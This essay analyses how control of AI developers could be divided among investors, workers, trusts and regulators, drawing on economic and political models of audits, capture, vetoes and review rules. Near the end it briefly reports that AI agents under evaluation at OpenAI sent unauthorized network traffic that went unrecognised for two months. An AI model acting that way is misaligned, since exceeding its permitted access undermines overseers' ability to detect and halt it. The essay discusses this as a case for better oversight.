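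Gailmard does not think free-riding is inevitable. Separate overseers order the right number of audits when audits are very cheap, or when they cost more than they are worth to all the overseers combined. At costs in between, overseers who deal with each other for years can learn to share the work, or an outside authority can require them to. Overseers also audit more when they gain something the others don't, such as public credit for exposing a problem. An AI developer's principals could use this by assigning each audit to a named party and publishing who found what.

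Even monitors who work hard may miss the same things. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards to nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001 could make the sites less secure. One reason was shirking, which resembles the free-riding in Gailmard's model, and another was that a single fault can defeat every safeguard at once. Sagan points out that parts designed to be independent may not be (quoted on the website Farnam Street). Three auditors of an AI model are not independent if they all use the same public tests or rely on the same records from management.

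Norman (2004) notes in *With safety and security, more can be less* that NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but the crash does not show what a smaller group would have found. Norman also summarizes Sagan's point about overcompensation, that people take more risks when they feel safer. Management might test a model less carefully because it expects auditors to catch any mistakes.

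Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on how much each guard slackens. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no protection. If each new guard instead makes the others 5 percent less effective than they were, total protection rises to almost 100 percent.

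Bunn's method gives the following results for the three monitors. In the row with a shared blind spot, 30 percent of flaws are invisible to all three, but each still catches half of all flaws.

| How the three monitors behave | Each catches | Together they catch |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort, fully independent | 50% | 87.5% |
| Each added monitor makes the others 5% less effective | 45% | 83.5% |
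| Each added monitor makes the others 15% less effective | 36% | 73.9% |
| Full effort, with a shared blind spot | 50% | 68.4% |
| Each relaxes to 20% | 20% | 48.8% |

Each monitor would have to lose almost three-fifths of its effectiveness before three monitors did worse than one. That seems like a lot, so free-riding probably weakens the case for several monitors without overturning it. A shared blind spot can do more damage than moderate free-riding, and a fourth or fifth monitor with the same blind spot would not fix it. An auditor with different methods, or with access the others lack, would be more useful.

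Bunn adds that having more people can make each of them more effective. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, and a larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks. Similarly, an auditor may be more willing to report a serious flaw if another auditor can confirm it.

There was no public data on how much guards slacken, so Bunn recommended measuring it in mock attacks. Overseers of AI developers could plant known flaws in a test model and compare how many each auditor finds alone with how many they find when others are also checking.

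### Harder to capture

A regulator may also fail because the company has won it over, which economists call *capture*. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that governments can limit capture by splitting tasks and information among several regulators, even if none of them is public-spirited.

In this kind of model, the government depends on a regulator to report what it finds. A company with something to hide will pay the regulator to keep quiet, perhaps with a job rather than a bribe. To keep the regulator honest, the government has to make reporting at least as rewarding as silence. Anything that lowers what the regulator can get for its silence therefore lowers the reward the government has to offer.

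Suppose an AI developer has weak security and has skipped some safety tests. Fixing each problem would cost it $4 million, and news of either would delay its launch, costing it another $6 million. A single regulator that knows about both problems could demand up to $14 million to hide them. To prevent that, the government would need to offer a reward of at least $14 million for reporting them.

If the government instead splits the work between a security regulator and a testing regulator that do not share their findings, the security regulator does not know whether the testing regulator has found a problem or will report it. If the testing regulator does report one, the launch is late anyway, and silence about security saves the developer only $4 million. To be sure the developer will accept its offer, the security regulator can therefore ask for no more than $4 million. The same limit applies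 to the testing regulator, so the government can keep both honest for $8 million instead of $14 million.

This protection depends on regulators preferring a small, certain payment to a larger, uncertain one. Laffont and Martimort explicitly limit their result to regulators who make only "safe" offers, which the company would accept whatever its circumstances. A regulator willing to gamble might ask the developer for $10 million, hoping that the other regulator had found nothing. The protection also depends on regulators not fully knowing each other's findings. If they pool their information and bargain together, they are in the same position as a single regulator. Limiting what regulators share conflicts with safety work, because a security flaw and a failed test may look minor separately and alarming together.

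Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that having two regulators instead of one reduced the extra profit a firm made from its private information, but also reduced efficiency. Losing some efficiency is reasonable if capture is likely and a hidden flaw could do great harm. The argument for two regulators is weaker if a developer can win over both in the same way, for example by hiring from both. Banks that answer to several examiners may offer evidence of whether splitting oversight works.

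A hearing may also be a cheaper check than a second regulator. In *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) consider a regulator that sides with the industry but has to hold a hearing, where advocacy groups can try to change its proposed rule. These groups can only argue, but they can still make collusion harder if they know enough to recognize a bad rule.

### Fewer reckless decisions

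One person with full control of a developer may be unusually careful or unusually reckless. Giving several people a say should make extreme decisions rarer. Suppose there are five developers, and one in ten potential controllers would release a dangerous model. If one person controls each developer, the chance that at least one developer releases such a model is 41 percent. If a majority of three people who judge independently must instead approve each developer's release, the chance falls to 13 percent.

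Contributors to AI safety forums who favor divided control think preventing reckless decisions matters more than preserving unusually cautious ones. A single developer can speed up the whole industry by releasing a more powerful model but cannot pause the industry by stopping its own work. The most reckless company may therefore determine how much danger everyone faces.

They also point to the companies' records. In their view, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, each controlled by one person, seem to have been less safe than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where control is more diffuse. Even if that judgment is right, six companies are too few to establish much. People who seek sole control may also be more willing to take risks, in which case dividing power at their companies might not have helped.

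Critics answer that a single controller who came to fear a catastrophe could stop at once, since even a reckless founder presumably does not want to die. A large bureaucracy may have nobody who can reverse the decision to continue. If the industry is already heading for disaster, unusual decisions may be its best chance of avoiding it. But the person willing to make such a decision would have to control a developer whose pause made a difference, and one company's pause might only let its rivals catch up.

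The voting example also assumes that most people who might get power are careful. If six in ten would release the dangerous model, a majority of three would release it 65 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for one person deciding alone. Requiring all three to agree to a release would reduce that to 22 percent. Adding more people from the same optimistic group and deciding by majority vote could therefore make a developer more dangerous.

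In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading control much more widely. He favors having companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. People, charities and governments around the world could buy shares in these companies, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The host government could block the release of unsafe products but would promise not to seize the companies.

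Bostrom's main arguments for wide ownership are that it would include more of the world than an American state project would, give powerful people a reason to protect the arrangement, and perhaps make rival countries less eager to race. Averaging out recklessness is not one of his main reasons. He also considers wide ownership more achievable than a new international organization. Safety would depend largely on the host government, and Bostrom doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up if AI advanced very quickly, so he suggests closer links between company and government, such as placing government representatives inside the company or creating a board to monitor it continuously.

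A company can have many owners but be controlled by only a few of them. Bostrom's example includes founder shares with 1,000 votes each, although he says that votes should ideally be spread widely too. He also notes that the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American public companies. He compares these managers to elected representatives who act for many people. But savers rarely choose an index fund for its views on AI safety, and someone with a few shares has even less reason to pay for an audit than either of Gailmard's committees.

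## The case that more principals make developers harder to steer

People who oppose dividing control among many parties often care about safety too. They argue that a chief executive who answers to investors, workers, trustees and regulators can defend almost any decision as serving one of them. In the economic models, separate principals weaken one another's incentives. Critics argue that the principals also lose the means to judge management, and that their disagreements let management make choices none of them can reverse.

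### A score to judge management by

In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), the economist Michael Jensen argued that a company needs a single measure of success because it is logically impossible to maximize in more than one dimension. He chose the company's total market value. A manager with orders to raise profits, protect staff and serve the public can point to whichever went well this year, so nobody can hold the manager to any of them.

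If an AI developer loses customers to a rival, its chief executive can tell investors that testing took priority. If a model causes an accident the next year, the chief executive can tell the trustees that the company had to keep up with the rival. Both explanations may be true, but the investors and trustees have no agreed measure of performance to check them against.

Jensen argued that maximizing market value also maximizes social welfare, provided there are no monopolies and no externalities, meaning harm to outsiders. A dangerous AI model could do outsiders great harm, so Jensen's case for having a single measure applies to AI developers much better than the case for using market value. The measure could include safety, such as profit minus $5 billion for each serious accident, but the principals would have to agree on the $5 billion and on what counts as serious.

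Tirole (2000), in *Corporate Governance*, explains why such a score is hard to build. Tirole, also an economist, wants companies to take account of everyone they affect, and asks whether managers' incentives could make them do it. Accountants can measure profit, and the share price reflects what investors expect today's decisions to earn later. Nobody trades an employee's or a neighbor's relationship with a company, so no price shows how employees or neighbors will fare, and there are only rough substitutes, such as the number of layoffs. AI safety has the same problem, since a count of this year's accidents leaves out a model that may help someone build a weapon in three years. Tirole adds that a good measure would weaken the case for serving everyone directly, because the company could sign contracts to compensate people for harm and then maximize profit.

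Because managers neglect whatever their bonuses leave out, Tirole expects companies that try to serve everyone to pay fixed salaries. Managers on fixed salaries work mainly for their reputations, but reputation is also a weak incentive when a company has many goals, because future employers cannot tell which goal a manager was pursuing. Charities get around this by hiring people who believe in the cause. Some AI developers may be able to do the same, but Tirole thinks it naive to rely on this in general.

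A legal duty to everyone does not help much either. In Tirole's examples, a manager who wants a bigger company can say that a takeover will save jobs, and one who wants to hire a brother-in-law as a supplier can praise his environmental record.

Miller (2025) argues in *Stakeholder Theory and the Challenge of Welfare Economics* that "best for all stakeholders" has no clear meaning until someone decides how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Directors who serve shareholders routinely calculate what future earnings are worth today. Boards that profess to serve everyone do no comparable analysis, although economists have tools for it, such as cost-benefit analysis.

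In *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation*, Magill, Quinzii and Rochet (2015) suggest giving employees and consumers new property rights and telling managers to maximize the combined value of those rights and the firm's shares. In their model this works perfectly if there is only one firm, but not if there are several firms or if people differ from one another. The AI industry has several firms, and many of the people a model could harm neither work for its developer nor buy from it.

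### Duties that nobody can enforce

In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) say they support the people whom companies affect and would protect them with laws and taxes, but they oppose giving directors that duty. The duty makes directors less answerable to shareholders without making them answerable to employees, customers and neighbors, who get no vote and no right to sue.

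Many American states have long had laws that let directors consider these groups when someone offers to buy the company. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita examined large private equity purchases made under these laws from 2000 to 2019. Directors obtained high prices for shareholders and often extra payments or continued jobs for executives. They almost never negotiated limits on the buyer's freedom to fire employees, and when they did, employees had no power to enforce them. The most recent deals were no better, even though executives were talking much more about stakeholders by then.

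They also looked at chief executives' pay. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, pledged to serve all stakeholders. At the 20 companies whose chief executives sat on its board, performance determined an average of 91 percent of the chief executive's 2018 pay, but only three companies tied any of the bonus to a measured result for stakeholders. At the hotel company Marriott, employee satisfaction determined 1 percent of total pay and guest satisfaction 2 percent.

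This is strong evidence against relying on a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests. It is much weaker evidence against a trust that appoints directors or a workforce that elects them, because those parties have power over the directors and don't rely only on their sympathy. Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt, however, that elections would solve the problem. Someone would have to decide how many seats each group gets and how a scattered, changing group such as customers would vote. Even then, a majority of the board could ignore the other directors, so a lone safety director at an AI developer could lose every vote.

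They also worry that lawmakers will put off regulation if companies appear to be policing themselves. A well-known safety trust could have that effect even if it rarely used its powers.

### How disagreement protects management

Hammond and Knott (1996), in *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?*, modeled American agencies that answer to the President, Congress and the courts at once. In models of this kind, an agency can safely adopt any policy that its overseers cannot agree to replace. The more the overseers disagree, the more such policies there are.

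Suppose management chooses how much to spend on safety, on a scale from 0 to 10. Investors want 2, workers want 5 and the public's representatives want 9, and each group prefers levels closer to its own. If all three must agree to overrule management, any level from 2 to 9 stands, because moving it in either direction makes at least one group worse off. If any two can overrule management, only 5 stands. Management picks the level closest to what it wants among those that will stand.

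| Who can reverse management | Levels that survive | If management wants 1 | If it wants 4 | If it wants 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 2 to 9 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Investors plus at least one other | 2 to 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Any two | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A single principal who wants 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

When every principal must consent to a reversal, adding a principal can widen the range but never narrow it. A fourth principal who wanted 6 would leave the range unchanged, and one who wanted 0 would widen it to 0–9.

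Every level in the range suits somebody, but all the principals can still lose if they don't know in advance which way management leans. Suppose that management is equally likely to choose 2 or 9, and that each principal's loss is the square of the distance between what it wants and what it gets. The average loss is 24.5 for investors, 12.5 for workers and 24.5 for the public. All three would be better off if they could agree on 5 and make management keep to it, because their losses would then be 9, 0 and 16.

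A wide range can help or harm safety, since it lets a careful management spend 8 against the investors' wishes and a careless one spend 2 against everyone else's. The principals lose the ability to decide which happens.

There is some evidence that dividing an overseer weakens it. Clinton et al. (2014) surveyed nearly 2,000 federal executives in 128 American agencies and bureaus, and found that Congress had less influence relative to the White House where more of its committees were involved. The survey compares two overseers, so the influence that Congress lost may have gone to the President rather than to the agencies. Similarly, if several parties share the job of pressing an AI developer for safety while its investors act together, those parties could lose influence to the investors.

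Caughey et al. (2019) point out that formal models treat an agency's autonomy as freedom to choose within a range, while historians emphasize its reputation, networks and ability to change what others want. Management may not need a deadlock if it is persuasive. A chief executive who convinces the workers that 4 is enough moves the majority's choice from 5 to 4.

### Choosing the order of the votes

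Majority rule produced a single stable answer because the principals disagreed only about how much to spend. It can fail to produce one when the options differ in more than one way. Suppose an AI developer can release a new model to the public, sell it only to a few large customers, or hold it back.

| Principal | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Launch | Limited sale | Hold |
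| Workers | Limited sale | Hold | Launch |
| Public | Hold | Launch | Limited sale |

The workers fear a public launch most. The public's representatives would rather nobody used the model, but if anyone does, they want outside researchers to be able to examine it.

Investors and the public prefer a launch to a limited sale, investors and workers prefer a limited sale to holding the model back, and workers and the public prefer holding it back to a launch. So whatever the developer does, two of its three principals prefer the same alternative.

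If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option that comes last wins. A chief executive who drafts the agenda and wants a launch can ask the board to choose first between a limited sale and holding the model back. The limited sale wins, and then loses to the launch. Principals who anticipate this can vote differently in the first round, and the board would then hold the model back. But the chief executive could still get a launch by putting the limited sale last instead.

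Miller lists Arrow's impossibility theorem among the results that a theory of serving everyone has to deal with. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can always give a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it compares any two options only by how people rank those two, and it doesn't let one person dictate the result. A better voting rule therefore can't remove the problem entirely. But not every disagreement leads to a cycle. If the public's representatives preferred a limited sale to a launch, the limited sale would beat both alternatives.

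### Playing one principal against another

Management can exploit these disagreements in several ways.

- It can cite one principal's demand to refuse another. When trustees ask for two more months of testing, the chief executive says that investors would withdraw. When investors ask for an earlier launch, the chief executive says that the regulator would object.
- It can give each principal different information. Investors might see the sales forecasts and the regulator the test results, with neither learning how much the forecasts depend on skipping further tests.
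- It can go to the friendliest approver. If either the board or its safety committee can approve a release, management will ask whichever is more likely to agree. It may also launch first in the country with the least demanding regulator.
- It can wait out a deadlock, as the UN inspectors in Iraq did, provided that it likes what happens by default.

Shareholders have trouble with selective information even when they are the only principal. Tirole distinguishes formal control, the right to decide, from real control, the power to determine the decision in practice. Shareholders have formal control over many decisions, but managers know more, so shareholders often approve whatever managers propose. This is reasonable if proposals that benefit management usually benefit shareholders too. When several principals must approve, management can describe the same proposal differently to each.

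Work by Tirole and Patrick Rey on joint ventures suggests why principals might not protect themselves by studying proposals carefully and comparing notes. A partner who has studied a plan and wants to change it needs the other's consent. If the other has not studied the plan and has different interests, it may suspect a trick and refuse. Since each partner knows that its suggestions may go nowhere, neither has much reason to study the plan. Shared control therefore produces the least scrutiny when the partners' interests conflict, which is also when they most need protection. Joint ventures, of which Tirole mentions Visa, MasterCard and Airbus as examples, can still succeed, but their partners mostly want the same product to work. An AI developer's investors and trustees may disagree about whether there should be a product at all.

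### Guardians who answer to nobody

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) apply the worry about accountability to the people who are supposed to protect the public. They define a *mission guardian* as someone who can override investors for the sake of a company's stated mission and whom investors cannot remove by an ordinary vote. They call such guardians "agents without principals", and OpenAI and Anthropic both have them.

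The usual criticism is that guardians will do too little. Nobody can reward them for achieving a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity, while investors, business partners, founders and employees with shares all push for profit.

The need for money makes that pressure hard to resist, as a version of Tirole's model shows. Suppose a developer needs $10 billion for a project that will earn $20 billion if it succeeds. The chance of success is 80 percent with an early launch and 60 percent with a delay for safety. Neglecting the project would be worth $1.6 billion to management and would lower either chance by 40 percentage points. To prevent that, investors have to leave management at least $4 billion of the earnings from success. Investors can then expect at most $12.8 billion from an early launch and $9.6 billion from a delay, which is less than the $10 billion they would put in, so they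 will not fund the developer if guardians are sure to insist on the delay. This is true even if an early launch would do $5 billion of harm to other people, in which case society would gain $2 billion from the delayed project and $1 billion from the early one.

Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may do too little, but add that they may also do too much. Guardians who answer to nobody can harm investors and also set back their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They cite the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI as examples. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors tried to stop sales in Israel, but the attempt ended with those sales secured indefinitely. At OpenAI, most of the directors who dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 soon lost their seats.

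Those are the only two companies Fried and Reiter know of in which investors had a sharp conflict with guardians they could not dismiss. The arrangement failed at both, but two companies are a very small sample, and at Ben & Jerry's it had worked for about twenty years before it broke down. Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail, and they say they do not know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians.

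They expect future companies to copy Anthropic, where a large enough majority of stockholders can dismiss the guardians. This "kill switch" makes guardians less likely to do too much and more likely to do too little. For example, if a guardian wants safety spending at 9 on some scale, but investors would dismiss them for anything above 6, the guardian will probably settle for 6. The kill switch also makes the company's shares less risky to buy, because investors can remove the guardians.

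### Employees who side with investors

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) argues that giving workers power at AI companies may strengthen investors' influence instead of balancing it. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their boards to resist shareholders, but they also gave shares to employees and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. These "superstakeholders", as the article calls them, want profit as much as any shareholder does and can do more damage by leaving.

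An employee on a fixed salary has reason to be cautious. Suppose one plan would leave the company worth $100 billion for certain, while another has an even chance of making it worth $300 billion or nothing. The salaried employee gains little from the second plan and might lose their job. An employee with shares can expect them to be worth 50% more, on average, under the second plan. Skilled AI researchers can also find new work easily, so they would lose less than most workers if the company collapsed.

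Employees can have large sums at stake. In February 2024, OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Suppliers have a different kind of leverage. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

If owning shares lowers the workers' preferred level of safety spending from 5 to 3, they will want roughly what the investors want. A majority of the three principals will then settle on 3, although the public still wants 9.

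The article states that it can only speculate about why OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023 unless Altman returned. Loyalty or belief in the company's plans, rather than financial interest, could have motivated them. Employees with shares also do not always put profit first. Google pays many of its staff partly in shares, yet they pressured the company into leaving Project Maven.

One remedy would be to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. But somebody has to measure safety, and a board that has itself come to favor profit could set easy targets. The article suggests an outside referee, perhaps one like Anthropic's trust. Such awards also typically pay out after three years, and some dangers may take much longer to appear. Developers could instead pay employees in cash, raised by selling bonds that the developers would not have to repay if they met their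 safety goals. But few investors are likely to want such bonds in the amounts that AI developers need.

### Whose single goal?

The case for a single principal is strongest when that principal has clear goals, but shareholders often disagree about theirs. Venture capitalists, who hope for one or two enormous successes among many investments, may favor risks that a pension fund would reject. A cloud company that owns shares in a developer also wants to sell it computing power. Tirole notes that shareholders may choose a gamble that lowers the company's total value, because lenders bear part of the loss. Shareholders at least have the share price as a common measure, and those who dislike the company's direction can sell.

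A more serious difficulty is that a single principal with the wrong goal will steer the company effectively in the wrong direction. If investors alone controlled the developer on the safety scale, they would get 2 every time. Adding workers and the public would give 5 under majority rule. Even if all three had to agree to reverse a management decision, spending would never fall below 2, and careful managers could choose more. Someone who thinks 2 is dangerously low would therefore prefer three principals to investors alone, even though the three steer less well.

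Tirole accepts that undivided control leads to biased decisions, and suggests protecting everyone else by contract. Lenders already protect themselves this way by forbidding a borrower to take certain risks or demanding repayment within a short time. People whom an AI model might harm have no contract with its developer, so the law has to protect them instead, as Bebchuk and Tallarita also recommend. A regulator that can fine a developer or block a release is a principal too, so under these critics' approach management would still have more than one principal, but it would have a single goal and limits on how to pursue it. Those limits have to keep up with the technology, and Fried and Reiter concede that governments have limited ability to regulate something that changes as fast as AI, so they can see the appeal of guardians inside the company.

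## The case that powers matter more than numbers

Critics of divided control would still let a regulator block a dangerous release, and supporters doubt that overseers who can only advise will achieve much. Both sides are therefore arguing partly about powers. People who hold the third position think the question is mostly about powers. Before counting a developer's principals, they ask who holds which power, which decisions each power covers, and what happens if the principals can't agree.

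### Vetoes protect whatever is already happening

*Veto players* are people or bodies that must all agree before the status quo can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the idea to compare governments in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000). To change a law, Greece needs only its parliament, while the United States normally needs the House, the Senate and the President. As in models like Hammond and Knott's, adding a veto player can make the status quo harder to change but never easier.

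Removing vetoes has the opposite effect. For years any member government could in practice block a European law. In 1987 the Single European Act replaced this veto with voting by large majorities. Hundreds of new laws followed, and the European single market was complete within five years.

An extra veto makes no difference if its holder's wishes lie between those of the existing veto players. Tsebelis calls such a holder "absorbed". A French president from the same party as the parliamentary majority adds no obstacle to the majority's decrees. But President Mitterrand, a Socialist facing a right-wing majority, refused to sign its decrees, so the majority had to pass them through parliament as ordinary laws. Similarly, requiring approval from a safety committee whose members all think like the founder doesn't make it any harder for the founder to release a model.

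Tsebelis does not say whether more vetoes are good or bad, because that depends on whether one likes the status quo. Once an AI developer puts a model on sale, the status quo is that the model stays on sale. A rule that every major decision about a model needs three signatures would therefore make a dangerous model harder to release and also harder to recall.

### Consenting to a release and agreeing to a halt

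Suppose an investor, a trust and a regulator decide independently, and a release needs the consent of all three. If each consents with probability 0.8, the probability that all three do is 0.8³, or 51 percent. Later, evidence of harm appears, and each favors a halt with probability 0.6. If a halt also needs all three, its probability is 0.6³, or 22 percent. If any one of them can order a halt, the probability is 94 percent.

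Sah and Stiglitz (1985) showed in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* that an organization rejects more good projects when every reviewer must approve them, and accepts more bad ones when any one reviewer can approve them. The table applies their method to reviewers who each approve 90 percent of safe models and 40 percent of dangerous ones.

| Rule for releasing a model | Safe models released | Dangerous models released |
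|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 40% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 73% | 6% |
| Three reviewers, two must approve | 97% | 35% |
| Three reviewers, any one can approve | 99.9% | 78% |
| Two pairs, and either pair can approve if both its members agree | 96% | 29% |

With three equally skilled reviewers, the share of dangerous models released ranges from 6 to 78 percent depending on the rule. This is good evidence for the third position, at least when the principals want the same thing and differ only in their mistakes. In the last row, a second pair acting as a court of appeal can do better than a single reviewer on both measures. Sah and Stiglitz proved that enough such layers would give perfect decisions if reviewing cost nothing.

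Their test for whether to require a second signature is the average value of projects on which the reviewers disagree. Suppose nine in ten models are safe and worth $1 billion each to society. With two of these reviewers, requiring both signatures is better than accepting either one if a dangerous model does more than about $3.4 billion of harm. Someone who fears a catastrophe will easily accept delays to some safe models. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, used a theory that covers both kinds of error to study NASA, which could launch an unsafe shuttle or ground a safe one.

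These figures assume that the reviewers judge independently. If the investor, the trust and the regulator all rely on the same test report and always decide alike, the release goes ahead 80 percent of the time instead of 51, and the halt happens 60 percent of the time instead of 22. If they worry about different things and their objections never coincide, the release goes ahead only 40 percent of the time. The halt might never happen, because at least one of them could object every time.

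When the three parties judge alike, they can act together more easily, but there is no longer a reason to ask all three. The chance that they all sign off on a dangerous model rises from 6 percent to 40 percent, the same as with one reviewer. If they follow a shared report only half the time, the chance is still 23 percent.

AI systems that judge other AI systems' work can make strongly correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading language models from seven families on questions about whether one statement follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel supplied about as much information as two independent votes. People's errors may overlap less, but three overseers who all use AI evaluators could reach much the same opinion.

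### Three ways to assign the work

Suppose a new model is a week from launch. It has passed its safety tests, but its security against theft is weak. What happens next depends on how the overseers have divided their responsibilities.

One body might have a *merged mandate* covering testing, security and the company's commercial health. It can weigh a late launch against the risk of theft and give management a single instruction. But it may quietly put revenue first, and nobody else has the power to object. The American agency that enforced safety rules on offshore oil drilling also collected revenue from the companies it regulated. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) recounts that the government moved to split up the agency a month after the Deepwater Horizon spill began in 2010. But *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) disputes the common view that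 merged mandates explain that spill, the financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. An agency with two missions can fail for other reasons.

Each body could instead oversee only its own subject, which is close to Dixit's remedy of letting each principal reward only its own task. The security body would halt the launch, and the commercial body could not overrule it or offer management a bonus for ignoring it. Everyone would also know whom to blame for a theft. But a problem that belongs to neither testing nor security could go unnoticed, and none of the bodies would be responsible for checking whether their combined demands made sense.

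Whether separate bodies waste information is less clear. *The Condorcet Jur(ies) Theorem* compares one committee that decides two issues with two committees that decide one each. If the committees are large and their members share the same goals, both arrangements can pool what the members know under the same conditions. An AI developer has few overseers and they often want different things, so the result offers limited reassurance.

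With *overlapping powers*, several bodies can act on the same problem. If the security regulator misses the weakness or has grown too friendly with management, the testing regulator can still stop the launch. Overlap can also prevent a company from choosing its own overseer. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) argues that after the financial crisis Congress overlooked overlap, which might have stopped banks from picking the weakest regulator and answering only to it.

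The drawbacks of overlap are contradictory orders and the free-riding that Gailmard described. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* concludes that coordination between agencies will often be worthwhile, because it can reduce conflicting policies while keeping some of the competition between agencies. For dangerous releases, overlap seems the best of the three designs if each body can order a halt alone, but it may be the worst if all of them must agree.

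### A named person, a supervisor and two clocks

In *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI developers. They argue that a developer is under control only if identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop and reverse that decision. Those people must also be held accountable if they fail to do so.

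- **A named person owns every consequential decision.** The developer records beforehand who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. Instructions that AI agents carry out repeatedly also need a named owner and an expiry date.
- **An outside supervisor works inside each developer.** It has the same access as employees, and its money comes from a pool that all the developers pay into. It can stop a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size or releasing a model above a certain level of capability.
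- **The developer publishes two clocks.** One shows how long a model took to build, and the other how long an independent team took to check it. The developer also states in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step.

A developer could start on its own by publishing the names, the time limits and a map of who can overrule whom. The supervisor's power to order a stop would need a contract and eventually a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops take effect only when an agreed number of developers have signed, so that the first to sign does not fall behind.

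The second measure would give an evaluator a veto rather than only a monitoring role. It also deals with deadlock, because the supervisor could impose a short emergency stop alone, but only a separate independent body could extend it. That seems a sensible compromise between the 94 percent rule and the 22 percent rule, since a mistaken halt would end quickly.

A veto is useless to someone who learns of the danger too late. In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorized network traffic from AI agents under evaluation, but they did not understand how serious it was until an audit in July. Before then, anyone with the power to halt the agents would have had little reason to use it.

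The case for these measures rests mainly on analogy. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, and accept that neither these examples nor the theories they cite prove the measures would work at an AI developer. They also disclose that three of their group work on tools for this kind of decision review.

Fan and Nguyen (2025) make a more conventional proposal in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. They would change corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. If powers matter more than numbers, the committee's value depends on whether it can stop a release by itself or only advise the other directors.

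### Powers that nobody dares to use

Carefully designed formal powers may achieve little if the people who hold them depend on others for money, computing capacity and staff. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, raises this objection to giving control of a company to "Alignment Stewards", outsiders with no financial stake in it. Investors usually pay a startup in installments, so a startup running out of cash has to keep them happy. Founders and key staff can threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

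Technology companies have particular influence because they supply both money and computing power. Deals that included corporate investors provided 89.7 percent of the capital invested in generative AI startups from January to mid-October 2023. Many of these investors also have strategic goals, such as early access to technology. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate investment units in which only 11 percent put financial goals ahead of strategic ones.

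In Weiss's example of the problem, the stewards want only what is best for society. A safety feature would raise a product's value to society by 10, but the startup's only investor threatens to withdraw unless the startup releases the product immediately. Losing the investor would close the company.

| Value to society if released at once | Outcome without the threat | Outcome with the threat | Loss to society |
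|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | No release: 0 | Company closes: 0 | 0 |
| −5 | Release with the feature: 5 | Company closes: 0 | 5 |
| 5 | Release with the feature: 15 | Release without the feature: 5 | 10 |

In the last row, the stewards have full formal control and the best intentions, but they still leave out the feature because an imperfect product is better for society than none. Only stewards who refused any compromise on safety would resist, and they would also block some useful products.

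The example assumes the investor would carry out the threat. An investor who has already put billions into a developer would lose a great deal by closing it, so the stewards might do well to refuse. Their position would be stronger still if they had enough money in reserve to finish the feature without the investor. The threat would then fail, and society would get the outcome in the second column.

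Supporters of the third position can therefore reply that independence is part of the design too. Under the pooled fund in *Who Can Say No?*, no developer pays its own supervisor directly. But paying inspectors is cheap compared with replacing an investor or a cloud supplier. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. No charitable reserve could cover that, so the reply is much stronger for the supervisor's independence than for the developer's. A legal stop power that applied to every developer would help more, because investors who abandoned a cautious company would find its rivals under the same rule.

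Overseers can also secure information in advance, though perhaps not completely. Weiss expects founders to understand a new technology better than any outside director, who may block a safe product out of unjustified suspicion. How much this matters depends on the product. Anyone can see that losing control of an AI system that selects targets for nuclear missiles would be catastrophic, but it is hard to judge how likely that is. A music recommender may use simple technology but have effects on culture that are hard to foresee, so an outsider could judge it as well as the founder. Giving directors access like an employee's would narrow the gap between their knowledge and the founder's in the missile case, which is closer to a frontier developer's situation.

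Even a supervisor with secure funding and good information may hesitate to use its powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but it never used the strongest ones before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that the supervisor record its decisions not to act, so that someone else can review them.

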